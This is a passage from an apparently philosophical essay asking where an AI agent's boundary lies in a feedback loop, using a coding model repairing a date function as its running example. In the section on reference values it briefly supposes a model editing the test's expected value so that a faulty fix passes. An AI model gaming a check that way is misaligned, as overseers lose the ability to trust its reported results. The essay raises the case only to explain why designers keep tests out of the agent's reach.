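The left side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes. The first term on the right is the most that any controller could remove with the same actions but without a reading, and the second is the information the reading gives about the state. So one bit of sensing lets a controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the most it could remove without sensing. Touchette and Lloyd specify in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that the open-loop term is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, not only the actual one. A reading changes which states are likely, and the same action may remove more entropy from the new distribution than from the old.

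The main example is a single bit, like a switch in a dark room. The switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone.

- Without sensing, the controller removes nothing, because a flipped switch is still equally likely to be up or down.
- With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the switch when it is up and leaves it when it is down. The switch always ends down, and the controller has removed the whole bit.
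- With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time. The remaining entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed about 0.53.

In the last case, the sensor also provides about 0.53 bits of information, so the controller does as well as the limit allows. It would do worse if the switch started down 90% of the time. The same sensor would still provide about 0.21 bits, but a controller that followed it would leave the switch wrong 10% of the time, as often as one that never touched the switch. A reading can therefore change what a controller does each time without making the final result more predictable.

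The value of sensing also depends on the available actions. If the controller could press a button that always set the switch to down, it would remove the whole bit without a sensor. The date function can be repaired in either way. Replacing it with a date routine that is known to work is like pressing the button, because it doesn't matter what was wrong with the old function. Adding or subtracting a day is like flipping the switch, because it only helps if you know which way the function is off. The loop therefore adds much more when the repair is a one-day adjustment than when it is a replacement.

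Entropy is also an incomplete measure of success. If the sensor in the dark room is always wrong, the controller always leaves the switch up, which is the wrong position. By Touchette and Lloyd's measure, it has still removed a full bit, as much as it would with a perfect sensor. Their bound limits how predictable a controller can make the outcome, but a predictable outcome may not be the intended one. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other cost functions.

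The bound still helps explain why the wording of a test result matters. Suppose a function has one of eight equally likely faults, and each requires a different patch. A message that identifies the fault provides three bits of information. If the model instead tries one patch and the test reports only a pass or a failure, the result provides about 0.54 bits on average, because failure was already likely. A harness that returns either kind of result closes the loop, but the fuller message may save the model several attempts.

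### Delay

A controller may also have accurate information that is out of date. The standard illustration is a shower with a long pipe between the tap and the shower head. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the water at the tap is too hot. At each step, the person turns the tap to remove a fraction *k* of the error they feel, but the water they feel left the tap *d* steps earlier. This gives

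*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − *d*).

Suppose the water has been 10 degrees too hot for some time, and at each step the person corrects 80% of the error they feel (*k* = 0.8). The error then changes as follows, where negative numbers mean the water is too cold.

| Delay *d* | Values of *k* for which the error dies out | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
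| 0 | between 0 and 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | between 0 and 1 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −7.6 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| 2 | between 0 and about 0.618 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −14.0 | −15.6 | 21.5 |

With no delay, the water becomes comfortable almost at once. With a delay of one step, the person keeps turning the tap towards cold after the water leaving it is already too cold, and the temperature swings back and forth before it settles. With a delay of two steps, adjusting the tap in the same way makes every swing bigger than the last.

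The upper limit on *k* is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), which falls to about 0.15 for a delay of ten steps. Someone with a very long pipe can therefore still get a comfortable shower, but only by making small adjustments and waiting a long time. In every row of the table, what the person feels changes what they do to the tap, which changes what they later feel. The loop is therefore closed even when the shower is getting worse, although delay limits how well the person can control the temperature.

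A slow result is still current if nothing changes while the model waits for it. If a test takes an hour and the model waits for the result before writing another fix, the result still describes the current file. The loop then behaves like the one in the top row, with hours in place of steps. The same is true if the delay comes from a person who goes to lunch before pasting the result back. But if the model makes two more changes while the test is running, the result may report a fault that the model has already repaired. Repairing it again could introduce the opposite error, such as subtracting a leap day twice.

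### The span of time

Some loops look open because nobody has watched them for long enough. Ashby takes an example from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who raised a group of ducklings in an incubator. At nine o'clock each morning, he put a black tray in their pen with a flat tin of water on it, and the ducklings ran to drink and wash. On the sixth morning the tin was empty. The ducklings still scooped at the bottom, squatted in the tin, dipped their heads and waggled their tails, and they kept up these washing motions for about ten minutes. The next day they ran to the dry tin again but soon gave up. On the third morning with the dry tin, they waddled up to it and left.

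An observer who saw only the first ten minutes might have concluded that the tray and tin set off the washing and that the results of the washing made no difference. Over three days, the results did make a difference. Both descriptions are right for the periods they cover, so whether the loop is open or closed depends on the time span considered.

The observation leaves some doubt about what the ducklings were responding to. Ashby concludes only that the change in the bath had some effect on them, which gives an arrow from the bath to the ducklings. For a closed loop, the effect should have come through their own acts, such as scooping and getting no water. They might instead have learned to recognise a dry tin by sight. Lloyd Morgan could have checked by letting a second group look at the dry tin through a screen for two mornings before letting them in. If those ducklings also walked away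 on the third morning, having never scooped at anything, then looking at the tin would have taught the first group as much as trying to wash in it did.

The same question of span applies to language models. In arrangement A, no result returns to the conversation, so the loop stays open throughout the conversation. It may close months later if the developer retrains the model on records of which fixes worked, but retraining changes the parameters, and so arguably changes which model is in the loop.

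### Loops that are more or less closed

A loop can therefore be more or less closed, in strength, accuracy, delay and span. Strength can vary even among models in the same harness. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark that gives coding models different combinations of feedback, compared feedback from tests that covered part of a problem with feedback from tests that covered all of it. Without a beginner's comments, six of the models, including DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct and CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, did about equally well with either set of tests. With an expert's comments, most models did better when the tests covered more of the problem. The influence of a test result depends on what else is in the model's context, as well as on the design of the harness.

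The distinction between open and closed loops is still useful despite these differences. A boiler on a timer has no path from the temperature of the house to its later burning, whatever threshold is chosen. But the differences complicate the step in the loop criterion that counts whatever is needed to close the loop as part of the agent. Suppose the harness in arrangement B stops returning test results. The loop that took a few minutes is now open, but a slower one may remain, because customers notice wrong dates on their invoices and complain to the company, and an engineer asks the model for another fix the following week. The fast loop needed the harness and the test, while the slow one needs the customers and the engineer.

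Anyone applying the criterion therefore has to choose a time span and a minimum strength of influence before asking which parts the loop needs. For the date function, the job suggests a span of minutes, which excludes the customers from the agent but not the test or the file.

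## Dividing a loop into agent and environment

Choosing a time span doesn't fix the third step of the argument, which counts whatever the loop needs as part of the agent. Bateson's blind man needs the street as much as his stick to find his way, so by this criterion the street is part of him too. Excluding the street requires counting only the parts on the man's side of the loop, which assumes the division that the criterion was supposed to provide.

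The order in which things arrive seems to be the wrong basis for deciding what belongs to the agent. A rule based on order would count only what somebody has to add to the world to close the loop. It would include the stick, which the man brought to a street that was already there, and the model and harness in arrangement B, which the company brought to a faulty file that already existed. But a builder may install the walls and the thermostat of a new house in the same week, and then the rule can't separate them. If a model writes its own test before repairing the date function, the rule would count that test as part of the agent, although it would exclude an identical test from last year.

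### The same loop from either side

The mathematics of feedback doesn't supply the division either. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a doctoral thesis, describes the loop with two variables, the agent's internal state *m* and the state of the environment *e*. At each step, both new states depend on both old ones, so two sets of probabilities describe the whole loop:

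*p*(*m*ₜ₊₁ | *m*ₜ, *e*ₜ) and *p*(*e*ₜ₊₁ | *e*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

Swapping the letters *m* and *e* gives the same pair of formulas. Biehl concludes from this symmetry that there is "no a priori difference between agents and environments". The formulas also allow for two sides that don't influence each other. Two coins tossed in different cities would fit them, with either coin as the agent.

Biehl shows how to construct sensors and actuators for any loop that somebody has already divided, so their presence doesn't break the symmetry between agent and environment. All the environment states that have the same effect on the agent's next state form one sensor value, and all the agent states that have the same effect on the environment form one action. For a thermostat that switches at 65°F, a house at 50 and a house at 60 give the same sensor value, because the thermostat responds to both in the same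 way. These variables only record how each side affects the other, and Biehl proves that adding them leaves every probability in the original loop unchanged.

The construction also works with the house as the agent. The temperature is then the house's action on the thermostat, and the signal to the furnace is what the house senses. This is awkward for the loop criterion, which identifies an agent by what closes the loop "between sensing and acting". Wherever the loop is divided, something can be called sensing and something else acting, even if the model and the faulty file are on one side and the test is on the other.

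Biehl also objects that defining an agent by the loop ties it to the same variables in every possible history. In the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. A glider is made of different cells as it moves, so it can't be identified with any fixed set of cells. A coding job that moves from one computer to another halfway through raises the same difficulty.

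### Being connected and being a part

Philosophers have argued about a similar step in the debate over the extended mind, the hypothesis that a person's mind can include things outside the body, such as a notebook. Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke at the expense of Andy Clark, the hypothesis's best-known defender: a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician.

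They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. It consists of showing that an object interacts closely with a thinker and then concluding that the object is part of the thinker. In their counterexample, nerve cells release a chemical that makes a muscle contract, but the nerve cells are not part of the muscle, and releasing the chemical is not part of contracting.

In this example, influence runs from nerve to muscle, so a defender of the loop criterion might hope that feedback makes the difference. The same authors also have an example with feedback, which Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, quotes from an earlier paper. Some thermostats contain a strip of two metals that changes shape with the temperature. The room and the air conditioning affect the strip's expansion, which in turn affects the air conditioning. Even with this feedback, the expansion takes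 place only in the strip.

The philosophers Don Ross and James Ladyman replied that talk of what happens "inside" the strip relies on a container metaphor that can't be translated into physical theory. Aizawa answered that the strip expands when it gets warmer and the room does not. He seems right about that. But a strip warmed on a workbench also expands, and it controls no temperature there. If acting is more like controlling than like expanding, the example doesn't show that acting takes place in the strip alone. It does show that a close connection, even a circular one, isn't enough to make one thing part of another, and the third step assumes that it is enough.

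The best reply is that the argument for the extended mind never relied on connection alone. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to failures of communication and denies that the objection defeats his view. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends a functionalist version, which identifies a mental state by the job it does. In the standard example, Otto uses a notebook to store information that other people would keep in their heads. Clark requires that such a notebook be reliably available and regularly used, that its owner trust it more or less automatically, and that its contents be easy to get at. On this view, the connection lets the notebook do the job of a memory, and doing that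 job makes it part of Otto's mind.

The functional argument gives a reason to count the harness's record of earlier results as part of the agent, since the record goes into the model's context on every turn. That reason doesn't extend to the file with the bug, because the model has been asked to doubt its contents. So the argument can divide the loop, which the loop criterion cannot do, but it relies on a theory of what memory is for.

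Adams and Aizawa also demand a theory, a "mark of the cognitive" that distinguishes thinking from other processes. They propose that thinking involves representations whose meaning, unlike that of a stop sign, doesn't come from social convention, but they admit that psychology has no settled account. To support the distinction, they pointed out that brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while the consumer electronics of the time could not. Computers now do all three, so those abilities no longer separate brains from devices, though the processes behind them may still differ. Zed Adams and Maher instead ask whether the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means.

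Ross and Ladyman doubted that any such theory would settle the matter, because they think there is no general fact about where a cognitive system ends. In their view, scientists should draw boundaries wherever that helps them describe what they are studying. Kersten (2016), in *Commentary: The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*, a response to their 2010 chapter, argues that the boundary can be a matter of fact once someone has specified the task. His example is Rush Hour, a game in which players slide toy vehicles around a board. One player might work out the moves in their head, while another might keep sliding the cars and looking at the result. For the second player, the system that solves the problem includes the board. Kersten's reply addresses the charge that the boundary is merely a choice of words, but it does not exclude the street from the blind man's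 system, because his method includes the board for the same reason that Bateson's includes the street.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem in deciding which parts of the brain belong to a mechanism. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers a criterion called mutual manipulability. Roughly, something is a component if changing it changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes it. Almost everything in a feedback loop meets this criterion. In arrangement B, for example, disabling the test makes the repair go wrong, and starting a repair makes the test run. Baumgartner and Casini argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) for replacing Craver's account, so the question is still open in neuroscience too.

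### The limit of control

A defender of the loop criterion therefore has to borrow a dividing rule from another field, and several fields have one. The rules are easier to compare if we split arrangement B into five parts: the model, the harness, the terminal, the repository and the user. The terminal is the program that runs commands on the company's computer, including the one that starts the test. The repository is the folder that holds the company's code, including the faulty file and the test. The user is the person who asked for the fix.

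Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary is the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", so a robot's motors are part of its environment even if it knows exactly how they work. So are its joints and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton are likewise part of the animal's environment.

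Reward is the clearest example of why the agent's boundary is drawn so tightly. A robot may compute its reward in its own circuits, but Sutton and Barto place that computation outside the agent because it defines the task. An agent that could set its reward to any number would have no task to learn.

Under this rule, the agent in arrangement B consists only of the model and the random draw that picks each token. The model determines the text of a tool call, but the harness may refuse the call or lose its connection to the computer. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* makes the same distinction between a command and the action that follows. A program that orders 12 rolls of paper at $2.10 may not get them, because the shop has run out or the price has gone up. The model can influence the harness, the terminal, the repository and the user, but it does not have absolute control over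 them.

The main objection is that the rule is circular, because one has to know what the agent is before asking what it can change. If the agent is taken to be the model, the harness falls outside it, but if the agent is taken to be the model and the harness together, the pair can send the terminal any command, and the boundary moves out to the terminal. Both choices satisfy the rule. Taken literally, the rule also gives strange results within arrangement B. The model cannot change its own parameters, so they would be outside the agent, but it can write almost anything into the file, so the file would be almost inside.

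Sutton and Barto say that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards of a particular task fixes it. In one exercise, they point out that a driver's actions could be defined as movements of the wheel and pedals, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the boundary can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. On that view, a harness that has carried out ten thousand edits without a failure could count as part of the agent, though a failed edit could change that.

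### Density of interaction

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon used the strength of interactions to find boundaries within a system. He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact much more strongly than the subsystems do with one another. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods they affect it only through their overall state.

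Simon illustrates the rule with a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between the rooms last much longer. The rule is attractive because it makes the boundary measurable. In this building, an investigator with enough thermometers could locate the thick walls without a floor plan.

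The philosopher John Haugeland applied Simon's idea to the mind in the essay "Mind Embodied and Embedded". He argued that a boundary between two components should fall where they interact in a way that is simple and narrow enough to be an interface. He thought the interaction between brain, body and surroundings was too rich for this, so neither the skull nor the skin was a good place to divide them.

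With a language model, the same reasoning favours a small agent. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and each layer passes 4,096 16-bit numbers to the next for every token in the context. That is up to 65,536 bits per token, while a token that leaves the model carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. These capacities do not measure how much one part actually influences another, but the first is nearly 4,000 times the second, which suggests that the model's layers form one cluster. If the harness, the terminal and the repository are on the same computer, they exchange data with one another far more easily than with a model in a distant data centre, so they form a second cluster. The user, who typed one sentence, belongs to neither. If the agent is the cluster that chose the fix, then the agent is the model alone.

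Biehl proposes a more exact measure of how strongly a set of parts belongs together. Take a pattern *x*, such as a particular sequence of events in several places, and divide it into pieces *x*₁ to *xₙ*. The measure compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if the pieces were independent:

log₂ [*p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*₁) × … × *p*(*xₙ*))].

Biehl then takes the lowest value over every possible way of dividing the pattern. If that value is above zero, each part makes the others more probable, and he counts the pattern as an entity. Two coins glued together so that they always match will both show heads with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for two separate coins, which gives log₂ 2, or one bit, so the pair is an entity. Adding a third, unattached coin brings the lowest value down to zero, because that coin is independent of the pair, so the three coins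 together are not an entity. Biehl gives soap bubbles as an example of an entity that is not an agent.

This measure can disagree with the bandwidth argument. If the harness always copies the model's fix into the file exactly, the text in the model's output and the text in the file each make the other far more probable, as with the glued coins. The file would then count as part of the entity, even though the connection between the model and the file is narrow. Biehl says the calculation is unfeasible for large systems without considerable approximation, so nobody is likely to run it on a coding agent soon.

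More generally, the amount of traffic is a poor guide to its importance. A test that returns "pass" or "fail" sends only one word, but that word can decide whether the job continues. Density also comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a threshold. Large models often run on several chips, with slower connections between chips than within them. A strict enough threshold would treat each chip as a separate agent, which few people would accept.

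### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. The term comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities. If *μ* stands for the variables inside, *η* for those outside and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

*p*(*μ*, *η* | *b*) = *p*(*μ* | *b*) *p*(*η* | *b*).

Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. Suppose it is equally likely to be cold or mild outdoors, a sensor reads the weather correctly nine times in ten, and a controller stores the sensor's reading correctly nine times in ten. The controller's record then matches the weather 82% of the time. But the sensor is a blanket between the weather and the record, because someone who has already seen the sensor's reading learns nothing more about the weather from the record.

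Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between what an organism predicts and what it senses. It uses blankets to define the organism's boundary. The blanket has two parts. Sensory states carry influence inwards, and the states inside do not affect them directly. Active states carry influence outwards, and the states outside do not affect them directly. For a single cell, the blanket would be something like its membrane. The rule is appealing because an investigator could in principle find such a boundary in data, without a prior list of which things are agents.

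In Arrangement B, the rule allows almost any of the five parts to be inside or outside the agent. A blanket around the model alone seems to fit well. The context can serve as the sensory states and the model's output as the active states, with the model's internal calculations inside. The model retains nothing between calls except what returns in the context, so once an investigator knows the context and the output, the calculations can reveal nothing more about the file. Another blanket surrounds the model and the harness together, and consists of everything that passes between that pair and the rest. A third surrounds the repository, with the model outside it. The condition is also as symmetrical as Biehl's loop, since swapping *μ* and *η* leaves the formula unchanged.

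In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that writers on active inference have confused two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is part of a statistical model and is used to reason with it. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the success of the mathematics doesn't justify the second use, which needs further philosophical premises.

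Whether the context and output screen off the model depends on how an investigator describes the model's parameters, even though the computers are the same. If the investigator treats the parameters as fixed numbers, the context and output screen off the model as described above. The investigator could instead treat them as variables that could have come out differently with different training data. If that data included the public date library that the company's repository uses, the parameters carry information about the library that never passed through the context, so the context and output no longer form a complete blanket.

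Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, raise a related worry about the free energy principle, the mathematical basis of active inference. The principle allows an observer to interpret even a simple feedback system as reasoning about its surroundings with a statistical model, although the observer supplied the model and the system doesn't contain one.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested whether the blanket condition and the theory's other requirements hold in some of the simplest systems it could apply to. These systems had weak connections, linear equations and random noise. The requirements held only for a very narrow range of parameters. Suitable systems had to lack asymmetries between perception and action, and such symmetry would be highly unusual for a living thing in its environment.

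Feedback can prevent a Markov blanket from separating an agent from its environment when both retain information about the past. Suppose a thermostat stores the temperature from an hour ago, and the house has brick walls that hold heat. Two houses may have the same temperature reading and furnace signal now, though one was much warmer an hour ago. An investigator could use the stored temperature to infer which house has warmer walls, so the present reading and signal do not separate the thermostat from the house. Adding all past readings and signals to the blanket may restore the separation, but the boundary would then be a record of the past, which is hard to think of as a surface around an organism.

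Blankets also make it hard to follow things through time. Biehl points out that methods that identify structures at a single moment, including Friston's 2013 formulation, then have to match them with structures at the next moment. When two similar structures collide, there may be no clear answer about which is which. Some work on active inference assumes the division between agent and environment instead of searching for it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), for example, starts with a perception-action loop in which the two are already distinct.

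### Asymmetry and self-maintenance

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), gave three conditions that deal with the symmetry directly.

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, so that it doesn't depend on an observer to pick it out.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is itself a source of activity in its dealings with the environment, and does more than undergo what happens to it.
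- Normativity: the system regulates that activity according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by them.

A bacterium meets all three. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it swims, and swimming the wrong way can kill it. The bacterium and the sugar solution around it affect each other, but the solution does nothing to keep itself going. Horibe and Suzuki describe how the norm shows up in behaviour. Bacteria normally swim towards sugars and amino acids, but swim away from them when the concentration gets high enough to upset their internal balance of water or acidity. Whether the sugar is good or bad depends on what the bacterium needs to stay alive.

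Biehl discusses a proposal by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues to measure part of this with information theory. They begin with the uncertainty that remains about a system's next state when the state of its environment is known, written *H*(*M*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ). If this is zero, the environment completely determines the system's next state. But a system that changes at random would get the highest possible score, so their measure of autonomy also includes the degree to which the system's present state determines its next one. Random systems are one reason asymmetry alone can't define an agent, since a fair coin isn't determined by its surroundings in this sense but has no purposes.

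In arrangement B, none of the software maintains itself. The company pays for the electricity and replaces broken disks, and the harness is in no danger if the date function stays wrong. Of the five parts, only the user meets the conditions, and the user isn't involved in the repair after typing the request. Under this rule, the loop that fixes the function contains no agent.

That answer is also the rule's main weakness here. The rule reserves the word "agent" for living things and anything sufficiently like them, so under it a coding agent isn't an agent and has no boundary to locate. The rule is also less clear in biology than the bacterium suggests. A hospital patient on a ventilator doesn't maintain their own breathing but can still make decisions and act on them. A beaver's dam helps keep the beaver alive, and the beaver repairs the dam. If everything needed for self-maintenance belongs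 to the agent, the dam is part of the beaver, which is the same problem as with the blind man's street.

### Where the reference value is set and held

A control engineer might instead include in the agent whatever sets or holds the loop's target, or reference value, because a loop's parts may all be equally necessary without all setting or holding that target. Powers used the source of the reference value to distinguish organisms from thermostats, and Horibe and Suzuki similarly distinguish living systems, which generate their own goals, from artificial ones, whose objectives come from outside.

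For the thermostat, a person sets the reference value and the box on the wall holds it. In arrangement B, the user sets the target by asking for the test to pass. The harness stores the request and includes it in the context on every turn. The repository holds a more exact version, because the test code contains the correct number of days, 2. The model works towards the target during each call but doesn't keep it between calls. The rule therefore includes the user, the harness and the repository but leaves out the model, the part most people would have named first.

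One objection is that whatever sets a target may itself be pursuing a target set by something else. Sutton and Barto describe a learning program for a bioreactor, a large vat in which bacteria produce useful chemicals. The program's actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, which serve as reference values for the lower-level controllers that operate the heaters and motors. Similarly, the user in arrangement B may have received the request from a manager who was responding to a customer's complaint. Tracing targets back to their source soon leads outside the loop, and an employee who accepts a goal from somebody else is surely still an agent.

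The rule also conflicts with the limit of control. Sutton and Barto keep the reward outside the agent so that the agent can't escape its task by changing it. They may be worried about cases like arrangement B, where a model that can edit the test could replace the 2 with a 3 and make its first, faulty fix pass. This gives someone designing a learner a reason to put the test out of the agent's reach. But to someone asking whose goal it is, a goal that the agent can't change looks like somebody else's. The two sides can agree on every fact about the repair and still disagree because they want the word "agent" for different purposes.

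### Five verdicts on one repair

The table applies each rule to arrangement B. "Either" means the rule allows the part to be inside or outside the boundary.

| Rule | Model | Harness | Terminal | Repository | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of control | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Density of interaction | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Markov blanket | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |
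| Self-maintenance | Out | Out | Out | Out | An agent, but outside the loop |
| Reference value | Out | In, holds it | Out | In, holds it | In, sets it |

Control and density give the same answer, and a Markov blanket is compatible with it. Applied this way, none of the rules picks out the model and the harness together, which is roughly what Reid and colleagues mean by an AI agent. The limit of control can pick out the two together, but only if someone first decides that the agent's actions are commands to the terminal rather than text.

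The terminal is the only part that all five rules either exclude from the agent or allow to be excluded. But the loop needs the terminal to run the test. Excluding the terminal is therefore the only point on which the rules can all agree, and it contradicts the third step of the argument, that whatever the loop needs is part of the agent.

Three of the rules don't require a closed loop. The limit of control and the density of interaction give the same boundary in arrangement A, where the model writes a fix and no result comes back. The formula for a Markov blanket holds in the weather example, where influence runs only from the weather to the controller. Self-maintenance does require feedback, since an organism's actions have to affect the conditions that keep it alive, and those conditions have to affect what it does next. A reference value also requires feedback, so the two hours set on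 a boiler's timer don't count as one. But in these two cases the loop shows only that there is a living thing or a target. Where the agent ends then depends on what keeps the organism alive or who set the target.

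## A language model without tools

In arrangement A, a model writes a fix for the date function, and no test result enters its context. The loop through the test is open, but the model's text can still come back in other ways. This can happen within a fraction of a second while the model is writing, after about a minute when a user replies, and perhaps a year later in the training data of a new model.

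### Each token returns as input

The fastest loop is text generation, in which each token the model produces goes back into its context. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan writes this process as a short program in which only one line runs the neural network, and points out that the loop is in the ordinary code outside the network. The network is feed-forward, like a thermostat's rule, so even this loop needs a second part, the program that draws each token and copies it back.

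Together, the two parts pass the test of changing an output and checking whether a later output changes. If an experimenter interrupts an answer and changes "2024 is a leap year" to "2024 is not a leap year", the model will probably then give a different number of days.

The active inference researcher Alec Tschantz argued that, in this sense, a language model's loop is already closed, in a comment on *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*. That online post is based mainly on the ideas of Jan Kulveit, who studies systems of humans and AIs. Tschantz describes the context as a grid with a fixed number of places, each of which can hold a token from a vocabulary. The model observes this grid and acts on it by writing. Its environment is anything else that writes to the grid, such as a person in a chat.

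Tschantz illustrates this with a model trained to write histories of human tool use. An outside process occasionally inserts an improbable word, and the model's next words steer the text back towards a normal history. If the insertions are predictable and all relate to bronze, the model instead moves the story to the Bronze Age. In active inference, desiring a blood temperature of 37°C amounts to assigning a high probability to observing it, so Tschantz is willing to call the model's probabilities its desires.

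Powers's disturbance test gives different results for the two responses in this example. When the model steers back to a normal history, something is resisting the disturbance, and the resistance would stop if the experimenter hid the inserted words from the model. When the model moves the story to the Bronze Age, it accommodates the disturbance, like a thermostat that responds to an open window by lowering its own setting. In active inference, both responses reduce a mismatch, but only the first is control in Powers's sense.

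Tschantz adds the caveat that an action normally changes the environment, which then produces a new observation, while a language model writes directly into what it observes. This is a serious problem for his view when nobody else is writing, because after the prompt only the random draw enters the loop from outside the network, and it carries no information about the company's software. If the model writes that a library function counts both end dates, reading that sentence back provides no further evidence that the claim is true.

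The loop is still useful, as paper is for long division. A model that writes out the dates from 28 February to 1 March 2024 may detect that it has skipped the 29th. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, a philosophical study of what language models are, report that asking a model to reflect on its output and correct mistakes can improve its performance dramatically. Developers now build this step into many "reasoning" models. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, maintain that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. That seems too strong for the skipped day, which a model can find from the prompt and what it has learned about calendars, but it is right about the library function, because rereading cannot reveal which version the company has installed.

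### Taking one's own words as evidence

Reading its own output can also mislead a model. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) begin with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead. The chatbot agrees, but says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. They argue that the chatbot treats its earlier sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu.

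In the simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and a model is trained on records of the expert's choices. In those records, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. The model then has to choose without this information, so it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1 and treats this choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, when the correct probability is still one half. It would make the same mistake if it picked box 2.

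The mistake is easier to see in another of their examples, which has five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best, but is a little careless, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Write *θ* for the best machine, *a* for the machine chosen and *o* for the result. A model that treats its own choice as evidence calculates

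*P*(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) *P*(*a* | *θ*) *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*),

while the correct calculation leaves out the middle factor:

*P*(*θ* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

The notation do(*a*) marks the choice as an intervention, an action the model took without knowing *θ*. The choice therefore carries no information about *θ*, although the result does. Suppose the model starts without knowing which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

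| Probability that machine 3 is the best | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After machine 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, the model has lost on machine 3 but is more confident in it than before it played. If it imitates the expert, the chance that it picks machine 3 again rises from 20% to about 27%, although it should fall to about 14%. Ortega and colleagues ran the game for 20 rounds, three times with each calculation, and machine 1 was always the best. In one run with the mistaken calculation, the model played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs with the correct calculation, the model ended up playing mostly machine 1.

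This may partly explain why the presence of their own text made the small models in Gumaan's experiment more likely to repeat a failed action. But a tendency to copy recent text would produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

In ordinary writing, the hidden fact *θ* is whatever information the writer had and the model lacks, such as the menu or the writer's intentions. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the rest of the context reveals the hidden fact. If the context included a photograph of the menu, for example, the model's earlier sentence would have little influence. They also describe a form of training that removes the mistake. The model makes a choice, and an expert who knows *θ* then reveals what they would have chosen. The training adjusts the model towards the expert's choice, but the game continues from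 the model's choice. The expert must be available during training, because a recording can't show what they would have done after a choice they never made. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

They conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. This is a good reason to distinguish generation from a loop through the world, although both are closed loops under a causal test. Writing things down may still be useful, because the calculation above is for a reasoner that draws every possible conclusion at once, while a real model may need several written steps to reach one.

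### The user's reply

A user's reply adds text to the context that the model did not write. Tschantz uses this to answer his own caveat, because a model can output a question that leads a person to supply what it needs. If the model outputs a question about whether the company counts both end dates, the answer may contain information that was in neither the prompt nor the model's parameters.

Suppose a user asks a model to teach them which years are leap years and to keep going until they get a hard case right. The model explains that every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400, and asks about 1900. The user says that 1900 was a leap year. The model explains the exception again and asks about 2100.

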